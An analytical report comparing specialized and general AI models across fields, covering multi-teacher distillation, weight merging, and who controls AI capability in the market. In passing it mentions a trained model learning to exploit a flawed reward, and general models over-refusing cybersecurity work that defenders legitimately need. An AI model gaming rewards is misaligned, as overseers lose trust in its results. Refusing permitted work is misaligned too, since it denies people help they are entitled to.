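But general language training still helps, even when the records are mostly codes. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) describes a general model that was trained further on hospital records. Leaving out that further training lowered AUROC on all four prediction tasks, and so did replacing written descriptions of diagnoses and treatments with bare codes. With bare codes, AUROC for predicting deaths in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772, because the model could no longer use what it knew about the words. Lang1 also got almost nine tenths of its training tokens from the internet. Both models used private data in addition to general text, and neither study supports leaving the general text out.

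### Finance

BloombergGPT was for a time the leading example of a specialized language model. Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced it in March 2023. It had 50 billion parameters, and about half its training data was financial text and the rest general. It beat open general models of similar size on financial tasks.

GPT-4 came out two weeks before Bloomberg's finance model, BloombergGPT. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) compared GPT-4's results with the ones Bloomberg had published for its model. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got 76 percent right and BloombergGPT 43 percent. GPT-4 was also better at judging whether financial news was positive or negative. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying names of people, places and companies, with a score of 61 against GPT-4's 57.

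The comparison between BloombergGPT and GPT-4 doesn't separate the effects of data and scale, since outside estimates put GPT-4's training computation at roughly a hundred times BloombergGPT's. But it does show how quickly a domain model can lose its lead when general models are improving fast. Most of BloombergGPT's financial training text came from the web, and only a little over 1 percent of the financial text was Bloomberg's own writing. A general developer could collect much of the rest.

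### Mathematics and code

In mathematics, specialized systems led at first, but general models caught up within a year. In July 2024, Google DeepMind combined AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. The systems scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

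A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contest's time limit. Google had given it extra practice on mathematical proofs, so the model was partly specialized. An experimental general reasoning model from OpenAI also scored 35. Specialized provers had improved as well. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems, as many as the general models, and wrote proofs that a program could check.

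General models have since moved on from contests to open research problems. These models find the proofs, but developers often still verify them with a narrow tool, the formal proof checker Lean.

In programming contests, a general model also overtook a specialized one. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI describes o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 with extra training on code and hand-written procedures for generating, grouping and selecting solutions. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, it scored 213 points, about average for the human contestants. The general model o3 soon surpassed it without those procedures, scoring 396 on the same problems, enough for a gold medal. As with GPT-4 and BloombergGPT, the general model was newer and stronger overall, so the result doesn't prove that the extra training was useless.

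Some specialized code models remain in use for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* mentions OpenAI's Codex series and Cursor's Tab, a model that suggests edits as a programmer types. Speed matters a lot for such suggestions, and a small model can be fast enough when a large one takes too long.

### Proteins, genomes, weather and board games

Narrow foundation models lead in several fields where the data isn't ordinary language. Researchers usually compare them with older scientific methods or with each other, because testing a general language model on the same tasks would make little sense.

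GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model from 2023, divides the globe into about a million points and uses 227 measurements at each, such as temperature and wind at different heights. A single snapshot of the atmosphere therefore contains about 236 million numbers, far more than a language model can normally read at once, even at one token per number. GraphCast has only about 37 million parameters. Trained on 39 years of weather records, it beat the leading European physics simulation on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures of forecast accuracy. It makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

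GraphCast succeeded because its design suits data spread over a sphere and because it could learn from decades of weather records, in which each snapshot is the correct answer for a forecast made from the one before it. Those records are public, so its success did not depend on private data.

AlphaFold 2, also from Google DeepMind, is a similar case. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of chemical units. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out over decades and put in a public database. At an international competition in 2020, it had a median accuracy score of about 92 out of 100, far ahead of the other entrants. A general model may have trained on everything biologists have written about a protein, but that text rarely gives the position of every atom.

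The Arc Institute led the development of Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. That is more than 200 letters for each of its 40 billion parameters, over ten times the compute-optimal ratio for text. That ratio may not apply to DNA, but a shortage of data clearly wasn't the reason for building a separate model. Evo 2 could often tell harmful changes in a breast cancer gene from harmless ones without training on labelled examples of the task.

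In board games, a program can even generate its own training data. AlphaZero, a 2017 system from DeepMind, was given only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and learned by playing against itself, including about 44 million games of chess. It used the same learning method for all three games but trained a separate network for each. General models are trained on a great deal of text about chess, but playing well requires accurately judging positions that nobody has ever discussed. Epoch AI uses AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as an example of extreme narrowness because it played Go better than any human but could do nothing else.

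Narrow models can become more general within a field. Microsoft's Aurora was trained on over a million hours of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned to predict air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. Language models are usually built the same way, with broad training followed by fine-tuning that takes comparatively little compute.

General models increasingly use narrow ones as tools. In the Virtual Lab, a project by researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, several copies of GPT-4o took roles such as immunologist and critic and planned the design of nanobodies, small proteins related to antibodies, against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The language models chose a narrow protein model to suggest changes, AlphaFold-Multimer to predict how the results would bind, and an older program to estimate binding strength. This process produced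 92 nanobody designs, and laboratory tests identified two with promising binding to recent variants. Because neither GPT-4o nor AlphaFold could have done the other's work, this arrangement gives developers little reason to replace either kind of model with the other.

### Whether skill in one field comes with skill in others

Domain models would find it harder to compete with general models if general models had one underlying ability that improved their work in every field. Researchers have looked for such an ability by checking whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. Psychologists estimate general intelligence from human test scores in a similar way.

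Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and calculated how closely each pair of rankings agreed. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Squaring 0.68 gives 0.46, so a model's rank on one benchmark accounts for a little under half of the variation in its rank on a benchmark from another category.

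*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component captured about half of that variation, and it looks like general ability because its main weights were all positive and similar in size. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found strong positive correlations in the results of 39 models on 14 benchmarks.

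There is a simple way to relate the two Epoch AI results. If every pair of k benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would capture a share of the variation equal to:

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

For 17 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, this share is about 75 percent. The actual share, about half, came from a different dataset that included only benchmarks created since 2023, and the researcher had to estimate missing scores. Still, the lower figure may mean that the common factor is weaker among recent benchmarks than the correlations suggest.

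Pooling models from different years also inflates the correlations between benchmarks. A model from 2025 is better than one from 2019 at nearly everything, so benchmark scores will correlate strongly across any collection that spans those years, even if developers improved each ability separately. Epoch AI notes this problem, and it applies to Krakauer's models, which span 2019 to 2025.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In one, a single deep ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In the other, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because developers pay for work on all of them. The analysis found slight evidence for the second. A smaller component separated models good at using computers and carrying out long tasks from models good at vision and difficult mathematics.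 Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of it, so the author called it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models equally good at mathematics.

If abilities are separate, every field needs its own data and practice. That would support the third premise but not the fourth, since Epoch AI's author expects developers to keep improving general models in every field as long as they have the money.

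The benchmark studies are also limited to general models, because they include only models that can attempt most of the tests. AlphaFold, for example, can't answer mathematics questions, so it isn't in the data. A narrow model could still beat every general model at the task it was built for, even if general models share a strong common factor.

### Public text, private records and other kinds of data

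One explanation for these results is that general models win where the knowledge is in public text, while narrow models win where the data is private or isn't language. This fits many of the cases. MedQA tests facts found in textbooks, and most of BloombergGPT's financial text was on the web. Lang1 was trained on private records, and GraphCast was trained on grids of numbers.

The clinical tools fit the data-scarcity argument less well. Much of what they search is published, and the general models in Feng and colleagues' study could also search the web, yet OpenEvidence beat them. Its advantage probably came from choosing good sources and tailoring answers to what doctors want. That is a reason to build a specialized product, but the product could use a general model.

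Formal mathematical proofs were scarce in public text, but developers could make up for this by having models practice on problems with checkable answers. Once they had a general method for this, they had less need for a separate mathematics model. In chess, results are just as easy to check and practice is unlimited, yet a narrow model is still the sensible choice. This may be because reasoning skills from other fields help with proofs but add little to a chess program that can already evaluate millions of positions.

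Privacy also explains less of domain models' advantage than it seems to, because a hospital can adapt a general model to its own records. Jiang and colleagues found that models pretrained on hospital records outperformed general models that were only fine-tuned on them. They did not test a frontier-sized model pretrained on the same records, which might well have done better. If so, the lasting advantage belongs to whoever controls the records, and that could be a general-model developer with a licence to use them.

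Narrow models seem to outperform general ones where general pretraining lacked the necessary data in a usable form and skills from other fields add little. This gives limited support to the prediction that data scarcity would push frontier AI toward specialized models, because the narrow models with the most secure leads learned from weather records, DNA and self-play, which are not running out the way text is. General models usually caught up with domain models that relied on text, except where the text was private.

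| Field and test | Domain system | General system | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: MedQA, 500 questions | 89.6 and 88.4% | 97.4, 94.2 and 90.2% | General |
| Medicine: 100 questions from ChatGPT users, 12 physicians | OpenEvidence, UpToDate | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | General |
| Medicine: 620 questions from OpenEvidence users, 149 physicians (Feng and colleagues) | Win difference for accuracy of 24.7 points | −1.5, −2.1 and −21.1 points | Domain |
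| Medicine: specialist consultations (Wu and colleagues) | Four clinical tools | Best four general models | Domain |
| Medicine: tasks with checkable answers (Warner and colleagues) | Win rate of 60% | 66% | General |
| Hospital records (Jiang and colleagues) | Lang1, 1 billion parameters | Fine-tuned models up to 70 times larger | Domain, by 3.64 to 6.75% |
| Finance: calculations from company reports | BloombergGPT, 43% | GPT-4, 76% | General |
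| Mathematics: 2025 Olympiad | Aristotle, five of six problems | Gemini and an OpenAI model, five of six | Level |
| Programming: 2024 Olympiad | o1-ioi, 213 points | o3, 396 points | General |
| Weather, protein structure and board games | GraphCast, AlphaFold 2, AlphaZero | No comparable general entrant | Domain |

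## Training specialists and merging them into one model

In 2026, several developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, began training specialists that users never see. They train copies of one model in different fields, then use those copies as teachers for a single general model. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models that have used this method, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. If it works well, a developer can benefit from scarce domain data without offering separate models, and the fourth premise of the prediction fails. Findings on how well it works conflict, partly because training changes some specialists much more than others.

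### How DeepSeek combines its specialists

*DeepSeek-V4* describes how DeepSeek copies one base model for each area, such as mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent work (long tasks in which the model uses tools). It fine-tunes each copy on good examples from its area, then applies reinforcement learning with problems and rewards specific to that area. DeepSeek also trains separate specialists for its three levels of reasoning effort, so some differ in how long they reason as well as in subject.

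DeepSeek then uses these specialists to train one student model. The student generates its own answer to a problem, and the specialist for that area processes the same answer, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. For the previous version of the model, DeepSeek instead trained one model on rewards from several areas together.

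"On-policy" means the student learns from its own answers. A student that only imitates a specialist's finished answers gets no guidance on what to do after its own mistakes. The feedback is also much more detailed than a reward, which gives a single number for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long.

The training program minimizes this quantity:

L = Σ wᵢ × KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

Here π stands for the student's probabilities, πᵢ for those of specialist i, and wᵢ for the importance DeepSeek gives that specialist. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. At a single position, if the student gives token v the probability p(v) and the specialist gives it q(v), the divergence is:

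KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v)/q(v))

Suppose the student is working out 7 × 8, and only three tokens could come next:

| Next token | Student, p | Specialist, q | ln(p/q) | p × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.47 | −0.235 |
| 54 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.208 |
| 63 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 | 0.277 |

The last column adds up to 0.25. It would add up to zero if the student and the specialist agreed exactly, so training raises the student's probability of 56 and lowers the other two.

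This is the reverse form of the divergence, in which the student's probabilities weight each term. It heavily penalizes the student for giving high probability to tokens that the specialist gives almost none. If the specialist gave 63 a probability of only 0.001, that row would contribute 1.06 instead of 0.277. The penalty for missing one of the specialist's less likely alternatives is small, so the student tends to concentrate on the specialist's most likely tokens.

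*Motif 3* used a version that takes less compute because it considers only the token the student wrote. The feedback is ln(q/p), which in the example is +0.47 for 56, −0.69 for 54 and −1.39 for 63. Its average over the student's own choices is −0.25, so it contains the same information, but the feedback from any single token can be misleading. DeepSeek considered this too noisy and compares the probabilities of all of the more than 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. *MOPD* (2026), which sets out the general method, found little difference between single-token feedback and a comparison over the most likely tokens.

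### Solar Open 2 and Motif 3

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion parameters and twelve specialists. Three cover reasoning in mathematics, science and code. Five cover agent work, including programming, search and office tasks. The other four cover instruction following, human preferences, safety and knowing when not to answer. Upstage still did some joint training, because it trained one model on a broad set of reasoning problems before making the specialists.

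The office specialists illustrate how scarce data can lead to specialization during development. Real office work is mostly private, and Upstage could not pay people to demonstrate tasks in hundreds of occupations. Instead, it generated tasks from public data, covering 11 industries and 12 types of work, and wrote software to reject tasks that contradicted their own attachments. It trained specialists on the results and then distilled them into the general model. Solar Open 2 scored 86.8 on the company's own test of Korean office work, compared with 3.4 for its predecessor. The new model was also much larger and had different pretraining, so the specialists probably account for only part of the gain.

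Adding another specialist only slightly increases the computing resources needed for the final stage. Most of the extra resources would go into training the specialist. Upstage sends each of the student's answers to one specialist, so scoring an answer takes the same amount of computation with twelve specialists as with two. The processors hold one specialist at a time, while copies of all twelve stay in ordinary memory.

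Upstage uses no rewards in the final stage, so the student can write one answer per problem instead of a group to compare, and it can't learn to exploit a flawed reward. But the divergence is lowest when the student matches the specialist exactly, so Upstage knowingly gave up a way for the student to surpass the specialists.

*Motif 3* describes seven specialists that all started as copies of one fine-tuned general model. Six were trained with reinforcement learning, one each for tool use, professional documents, mathematics, both code and science, chat, and both long documents and knowing when not to answer. The seventh, for software engineering, was fine-tuned on solutions that had passed tests. The developers had 13 kinds of checker and grouped related ones together, so each specialist corresponds only roughly to a single field.

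### Why developers avoid training on everything at once

The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes problems with two alternatives to merging specialists. Training one model on all fields together can push its parameters in competing directions. If a developer instead trains it on one field after another, the result may depend on the order, partly because of forgetting.

Motif's rewards show how training updates can conflict. Its specialist for long documents gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, about 0.33 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. If it has a 20 percent chance of being right, it earns more on average by declining. Under an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, declining earns nothing, so the model should always guess. A model trained with both rewards would get conflicting updates about guessing unless it learned to tell which kind of question it was facing.

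Separate training also has practical advantages. A program can check most mathematical answers quickly, but one of Motif's terminal tasks can run for an hour. Rewards also vary much more in some fields than in others. Training each specialist separately lets a developer choose suitable settings for each field and lets teams work in parallel. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports difficulty getting good performance in every field with joint training.

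*MOPD* directly compares training methods on a model with 30 billion parameters. Distilling several specialists into one student beat joint reinforcement learning, training on one field after another, fine-tuning on the specialists' answers, and combining the specialists' parameters. It led the next-best method by 5.5 points on a normalized scale. In every field, the student closed 91 to 95 percent of the gap between its starting performance and the specialist's. This is the strongest evidence for the method, although it comes from the paper that proposed it.

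### Combining parameters without training

Weight merging is much cheaper than distillation. Because the specialists are copies of one model, each parameter in one corresponds to a parameter in the others, and a developer can combine them directly. In the version known as task arithmetic, the merged parameters are:

θ = θ₀ + λ × Σ(θᵢ − θ₀)

θ₀ is the original model, θᵢ is specialist i, and λ sets how strongly to apply the changes. The drawback is that the change that helps with mathematics also affects the model when it is writing code, where it may do harm.

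Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, reduced this problem when merging two specialists from the Olmo 3 family, one for mathematics and one for code. For each layer, they calculated the parameters that best reproduced the mathematics specialist's output on mathematical text and the code specialist's output on code. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it needs no training. They had each specialist answer 256 problems and kept 175 mathematics answers and 92 code answers that were complete and correct. Discarding answers that got stuck repeating themselves was important because, although few, they were very long.

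The merged model averaged 61.1 percent on seven tests, against 59.8 for the mathematics specialist and 53.6 for the code specialist. That average somewhat overstates the merged model's advantage, because each specialist is weak outside its own field. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, the merged model scored 38.3 percent against the mathematics specialist's 43.3, and on one code test it scored 84.1 against the code specialist's 86.0. It was slightly ahead on a set of Olympiad problems. The merged model mostly came close to the specialists in their own fields without beating them, which is a good result for a few hours of computation per specialist.

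Developers can also use both methods. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes merging the parameters of five specialists in images and text to give the student a better starting point, then distilling from the same five.

### When the merged model falls short

In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got much worse results than the original method's developers. They trained specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following at three model sizes. At every size, a student model taught by all three specialists did no better on average than one taught by the best single specialist.

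| Average score, percent | 9 billion parameters | 4 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student of one specialist | 58.5 | 50.9 | 28.8 |
| Student of all three | 58.4 | 50.3 | 26.6 |
| Student of all three, with rescaled feedback | 59.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.5 | 53.2 | 32.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 62.6 | 55.9 | 32.9 |

The cause was mostly unbalanced feedback. The instruction-following specialist differed from the student much more than the mathematics specialist did. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its feedback made up 94 percent of the first update, although only about 1 percent of the tokens came from its field. The student therefore learned little mathematics, even though a student taught only by the mathematics specialist learned it well. Li and colleagues fixed much of this by measuring how widely each field's feedback varied and scaling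 it towards a common level. Most of the benefit came from reducing the instruction-following feedback.

The original students may also have needed more training. After twice as many updates, the 4-billion-parameter student of all three specialists scored 51.6 percent, slightly above the 51.2 percent for the student of the best specialist alone. The smallest student of all three was still behind. The two simpler methods scored higher than even the rescaled version, which is some evidence against the view that the student must learn from its own answers. But the comparison isn't quite equal, since fine-tuning used longer answers and a different amount of computation.

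*Open-MOPD* (2026) also studies imbalance between fields and attributes it to differences in answer length and in how far the student is from each specialist, and to outdated rewards. A developer therefore still has to decide how much weight to give each specialist, which is part of the balancing problem that separate training was supposed to avoid.

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) reported in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* that a student model beat each of its four specialists on that specialist's own task. The tasks were puzzles with checkable answers, such as reaching a target number by arithmetic. The student averaged 58.8 percent over the course of training, compared with 44.7 percent for the specialists.

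In their method, the student still learns from its own rewards in the final stage. The method compares each specialist with the same model before reinforcement learning to find the direction in which training changed its probabilities, then enlarges the part of each student update that lies along that direction. It does this even when the rewards push the student the opposite way, so the student can move away from a specialist that was wrong.

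The student's larger size makes the result less surprising. It had 8 billion parameters and each specialist had 4 billion, so it could probably have beaten them without any teachers. Joint reinforcement learning on all four puzzles gave it an average of 47.7 percent, which was above the specialists. Ordinary distillation from the four specialists gave it 43.1 percent and levelled off near their average. Park and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a merged student can surpass its teachers when it is larger and still gets rewards, but they don't show that merging alone is enough. Their joint-training result also suggests that competing updates are not always a serious problem.

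### What closed labs do

The models that *MOPD-Router* names as using the method all have open weights. The evidence about closed labs is less direct. OpenAI's o1-ioi and Google's Olympiad version of Gemini were partly specialized, but neither shows whether the company distilled its version back into the models it sells.

Closed labs have the same reasons to use this method, since they also have many fields to cover and many teams working at once. Some may well use it or something similar. But they could also have found better ways to balance joint training, and with enough compute they might care less about its inefficiencies.

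### A general product from specialized development

With this method, a company can specialize much more internally while its products remain general. Upstage trained twelve specialists and released one model. It could train fifty next year, each with its own generated tasks, hired experts and graders, and still release one model. Counting the models on the market would miss these specialists. Whether anyone should test them is a separate question.

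This fits the third premise of the prediction better than the fourth. When domain data is scarce, it may make sense to build a specialist and merge it.

### What would bring separate models back

Specialists can drift too far apart to merge easily. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied six specialists, each trained with large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. To measure the drift, they compared the student model's 32 most likely tokens at each position with the specialist's top 32. The overlap ranged from 69 percent for general reasoning to 86 percent for perception.

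Ordinary distillation recovered only 30.0 percent of the specialists' average gain over the starting model, and the best form of weight merging recovered 42.3 percent. On business tasks that required tools, the distilled student ended up worse than it had started. Liang and colleagues raised the recovery to 97.0 percent by changing several steps:

- They started from an average of the student's and specialists' parameters, which brought the student closer to every specialist.
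- They chose problems that the specialist could solve and the student could not.
- They gave each specialist equal weight, regardless of how long its answers were.
- They added a frozen copy of the starting student as another teacher, to keep the student from losing what it already knew.
- They finished with a short extra round for skills that still lagged.

The specialists beat the starting model by only 3.6 points on average, so the difference between 30 and 97 percent recovery is about 2.4 points. Many of the tests were also internal to Kuaishou, where most of the researchers work. Still, the study helps explain why others disagree. Liang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning alone tends to keep specialists close to the original model, and that simple methods then work well, which fits the good results for task arithmetic in Li and colleagues' experiments. But when Liang and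 colleagues tried a similar rescaling of feedback on their own specialists, it worked worse than weighting them equally, so there may be no single best way to balance them.

Even the improved recipe requires specialists that share an architecture and a starting model. *MOPD* found that teachers with the same origin as the student were critical for stable training, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that results are sensitive to a mismatch between teacher and student. GraphCast and AlphaFold have neither a language model's architecture nor its vocabulary, so these methods could not merge them into a language model. The narrow models most likely to keep their lead over general models are therefore also the hardest to merge into one, though a general model can use them as tools.

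Data owners could also insist on separate models. A hospital might let a developer train a specialist on its records on the condition that nobody uses the specialist to improve other products. The contract would have to forbid distillation explicitly, because a rule against sharing the records would not prevent it. The student model learns from the probabilities the specialist assigns to the student's answers, so it never needs to see the records. A hospital that ran the specialist on its own computers could prevent this by withholding those probabilities. If many owners of valuable data imposed such terms, developers would have to keep their specialists separate even where merging worked perfectly.

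For customers who want many skills, one merged model is clearly cheaper to serve than separate specialists. At one byte per parameter, twelve models the size of Solar Open 2 would take up 3,000 gigabytes of memory, while the merged model takes up 250. But a customer who needs only one skill, millions of times a day, may do better with a much smaller model, and code completion is a likely case. Solar Open 2 uses 15 billion parameters for each token, so a specialist with 1 billion would need about a fifteenth of the computation. A developer could make that specialist by distilling the general model, though, and would then need little scarce domain data.

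## Who would hold the capability

Concentration in AI can mean that one system has a great deal of ability, or that a few organizations control most of the systems people use. If developers sold specialized models separately instead of merging them, ability would be spread across more systems, but more organizations would not necessarily control them.

Suppose forty firms each sell one domain model, for anything from tax law to ship maintenance. All forty models are derivatives of just three base models: 20 firms use one base, 12 use another and 8 use the remaining one. Customers see forty independent suppliers, but three developers chose the text that all forty models learned from. Economists measure this kind of concentration with the sum of squared market shares. Its inverse is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be equally concentrated:

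n = 1/Σ sᵢ²

If the forty firms have equal sales, n is 40 when we count by seller but 2.6 when we count by base model, because the base models' shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The number of models does not by itself determine how many organizations control the capability. One company could sell forty narrow models and control all of them, while thousands of organizations could each run their own copy of one very capable open-weight model.

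A developer's power over derivatives of its base model depends mainly on who holds the parameters. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models but keeps the fine-tuned models on its own computers. In May 2026 it announced that it would end this self-service fine-tuning. According to a notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, and their fine-tuned models will stop working when OpenAI retires the base model. A firm that sells such a derivative will then have to rebuild it on another base. A firm that has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't face this risk, although the developer can still stop releasing newer versions.

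### Cheaper models and private data

The main economic argument for dispersion is price. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, it adds, custom models might still cost slightly less. The paper uses this to argue that general ability could arise from networks of agents, but the argument about price doesn't depend on that conclusion.

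For example, an insurer that sorts 10 million letters a year might choose between a large model that costs 1 cent a letter and gets 99 percent right, and a small one that costs a twentieth as much and gets 98 percent right. The small model would save $95,000 a year but make 100,000 more mistakes, so it is the better choice if the average mistake costs less than 95 cents. A misfiled letter may well cost less than that, but a missed tumour certainly costs more, so the argument for small models is strongest for routine work.

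The financial case for a small specialized model also gets weaker as prices fall. If both models cost a tenth as much, the insurer would save only $9,500 a year, which probably wouldn't pay for someone to maintain the small model. In any case, only heavy users recover the cost of pretraining their own model. And a cheap model doesn't have to be specialized or come from a new company, since the large labs also sell small general models.

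Data ownership is a better reason to expect many organizations to hold the capability. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have records that AI labs lack, and the NYU Langone hospital system used its own to build the Lang1 model. Gartner (2025) expected companies to start selling access to their own models, even to competitors.

Data owners can also let developers use their data without letting them train on it. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes an academic publisher that lets AI research products retrieve passages from selected books but withholds the right to train on them. This protects the publisher's bargaining position, because the publisher can end retrieval when a contract expires, whereas a developer can't easily remove what a model has learned.

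Many data owners will probably buy access to an AI lab's model rather than build their own, because a lab can spread the cost of development over many customers. Amgen, Moderna and Novo Nordisk, all drug companies with plenty of private data, are customers for OpenAI's life-science model.

Open-weight models make it much cheaper to enter the market. A firm that fine-tunes one with five passes over 300 million tokens processes 1.5 billion tokens, while DeepSeek's pretraining run processed 22,000 times as many. This is why a market could have a great many derivatives built on very few base models.

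*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) examines usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models. By late 2025, open-weight models processed about a third of its tokens. Models from the ten largest open-weight developers processed 33.8 trillion tokens in a year, of which DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion. By the formula above, these developers' shares were as concentrated as those in a market with about four equal developers. The market was becoming less concentrated, and by the end of the period no open model had more than a quarter of the open-weight tokens.

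### Testing Gartner's forecast

Gartner forecast that by 2027 task-specific models would be used at least three times as much as general ones, but its announcement gave no method. Its later spending figures allow a partial test. The first column below is from Gartner (2025), and the others are from Gartner (2026).

| Spending on generative models | 2025, first forecast | 2025, revised | 2026, forecast |
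|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | $1.1 billion | $1.6 billion | $4.9 billion |
| General | $13.1 billion | $11.4 billion | $23.4 billion |
| Specialized share | 8% | 12% | 17% |

Spending on specialized models is growing faster than Gartner first expected, but it is still about a fifth of spending on general models. If both kept growing at their 2026 rates, they would be equal around 2030.

This doesn't refute the forecast, because the forecast was about usage. Specialized models could handle three times as many tokens on a fifth of the spending if their average price per token were about a fourteenth of the price of general models. That is possible for small models. Companies that run free open-weight models on their own computers may also add a lot to usage but little to spending on models.

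Direct evidence on usage is mixed. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share among open-weight models on OpenRouter. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article from the company Mozilla.ai, objects that people mostly run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter can't count the use. Mozilla.ai was promoting a tool for tracking such use, but the objection is sound, and Aubakirova and colleagues had already made the same point. Sorting models by size also reveals little about specialization, since a small model can be general.

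Programming grew from about 11 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. By then xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a model built for coding, was handling more tokens than any other reasoning model. Specialized models can therefore become widely used, but this one came from a frontier lab. Anthropic's Claude models, which are general, still received over 60 percent of the money spent on programming for most of the period.

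### Buying data

The market for expert data shows that AI labs and data owners are willing to pay for scarce material. 姚 reports that Snorkel AI, which used to sell labelling tools, now sells finished datasets to technology companies, research institutions and drug companies. Its revenue grew 18-fold in a year, and investors valued it at more than $3.5 billion.

This market favours large developers because the cost of a dataset doesn't depend on how many people use the resulting model. The same is true of training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise, such as a mock accounting system. A $1 million environment costs 1 cent per user for a company with 100 million users, and $100 per user for a company with 10,000. A smaller company can still make a profit if its customers will pay a lot for one skill.

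Exclusive licences could increase the advantage. Suppose five developers would each pay a hospital group $10 million to train on its records. The group would want at least $50 million to license them to only one. A developer should pay that only if keeping the other four out is worth more than $40 million to it. This seems unlikely for ordinary medical records, since the others could go to another hospital group. An exclusive licence is more plausible for data that nobody else has, such as a drug company's decades of failed experiments.

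The developer of a general model could use an exclusive data licence to add a skill that rivals can't copy, or a small firm could use one to build a model for a single domain. Data scarcity makes such licences more valuable to both, so it doesn't by itself favour small firms.

### Labs' own domain models

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* calls it the company's first domain-specific series and says it is fine-tuned, which would make it a derivative.

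OpenAI decides who can use GPT‑Rosalind. According to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), customers must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved users. The company at first accepted only businesses in the United States, then extended access to eligible organizations worldwide in June. The model came out of its research preview in September. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for some academic laboratories.

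On OpenAI's own tests, the specialized model's lead is modest. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) compares the June version with the general model GPT-5.5:

| Test | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7.2% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% |
| Laboratory protocols | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5.3% |

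The next general model might easily close a gap of one or two points. The 31 percent saving on genomics is arguably a better reason to use the specialized model, at least for a company that runs long analyses.

Labs may also build a specialized model to give selected users help that a general model would refuse. In cybersecurity, general models refuse many requests that could help an attacker, and these refusals also hinder people who test defences for a living. In May 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of defenders a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was a separate model largely because its users had different permissions. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and had trained it mainly to refuse less.

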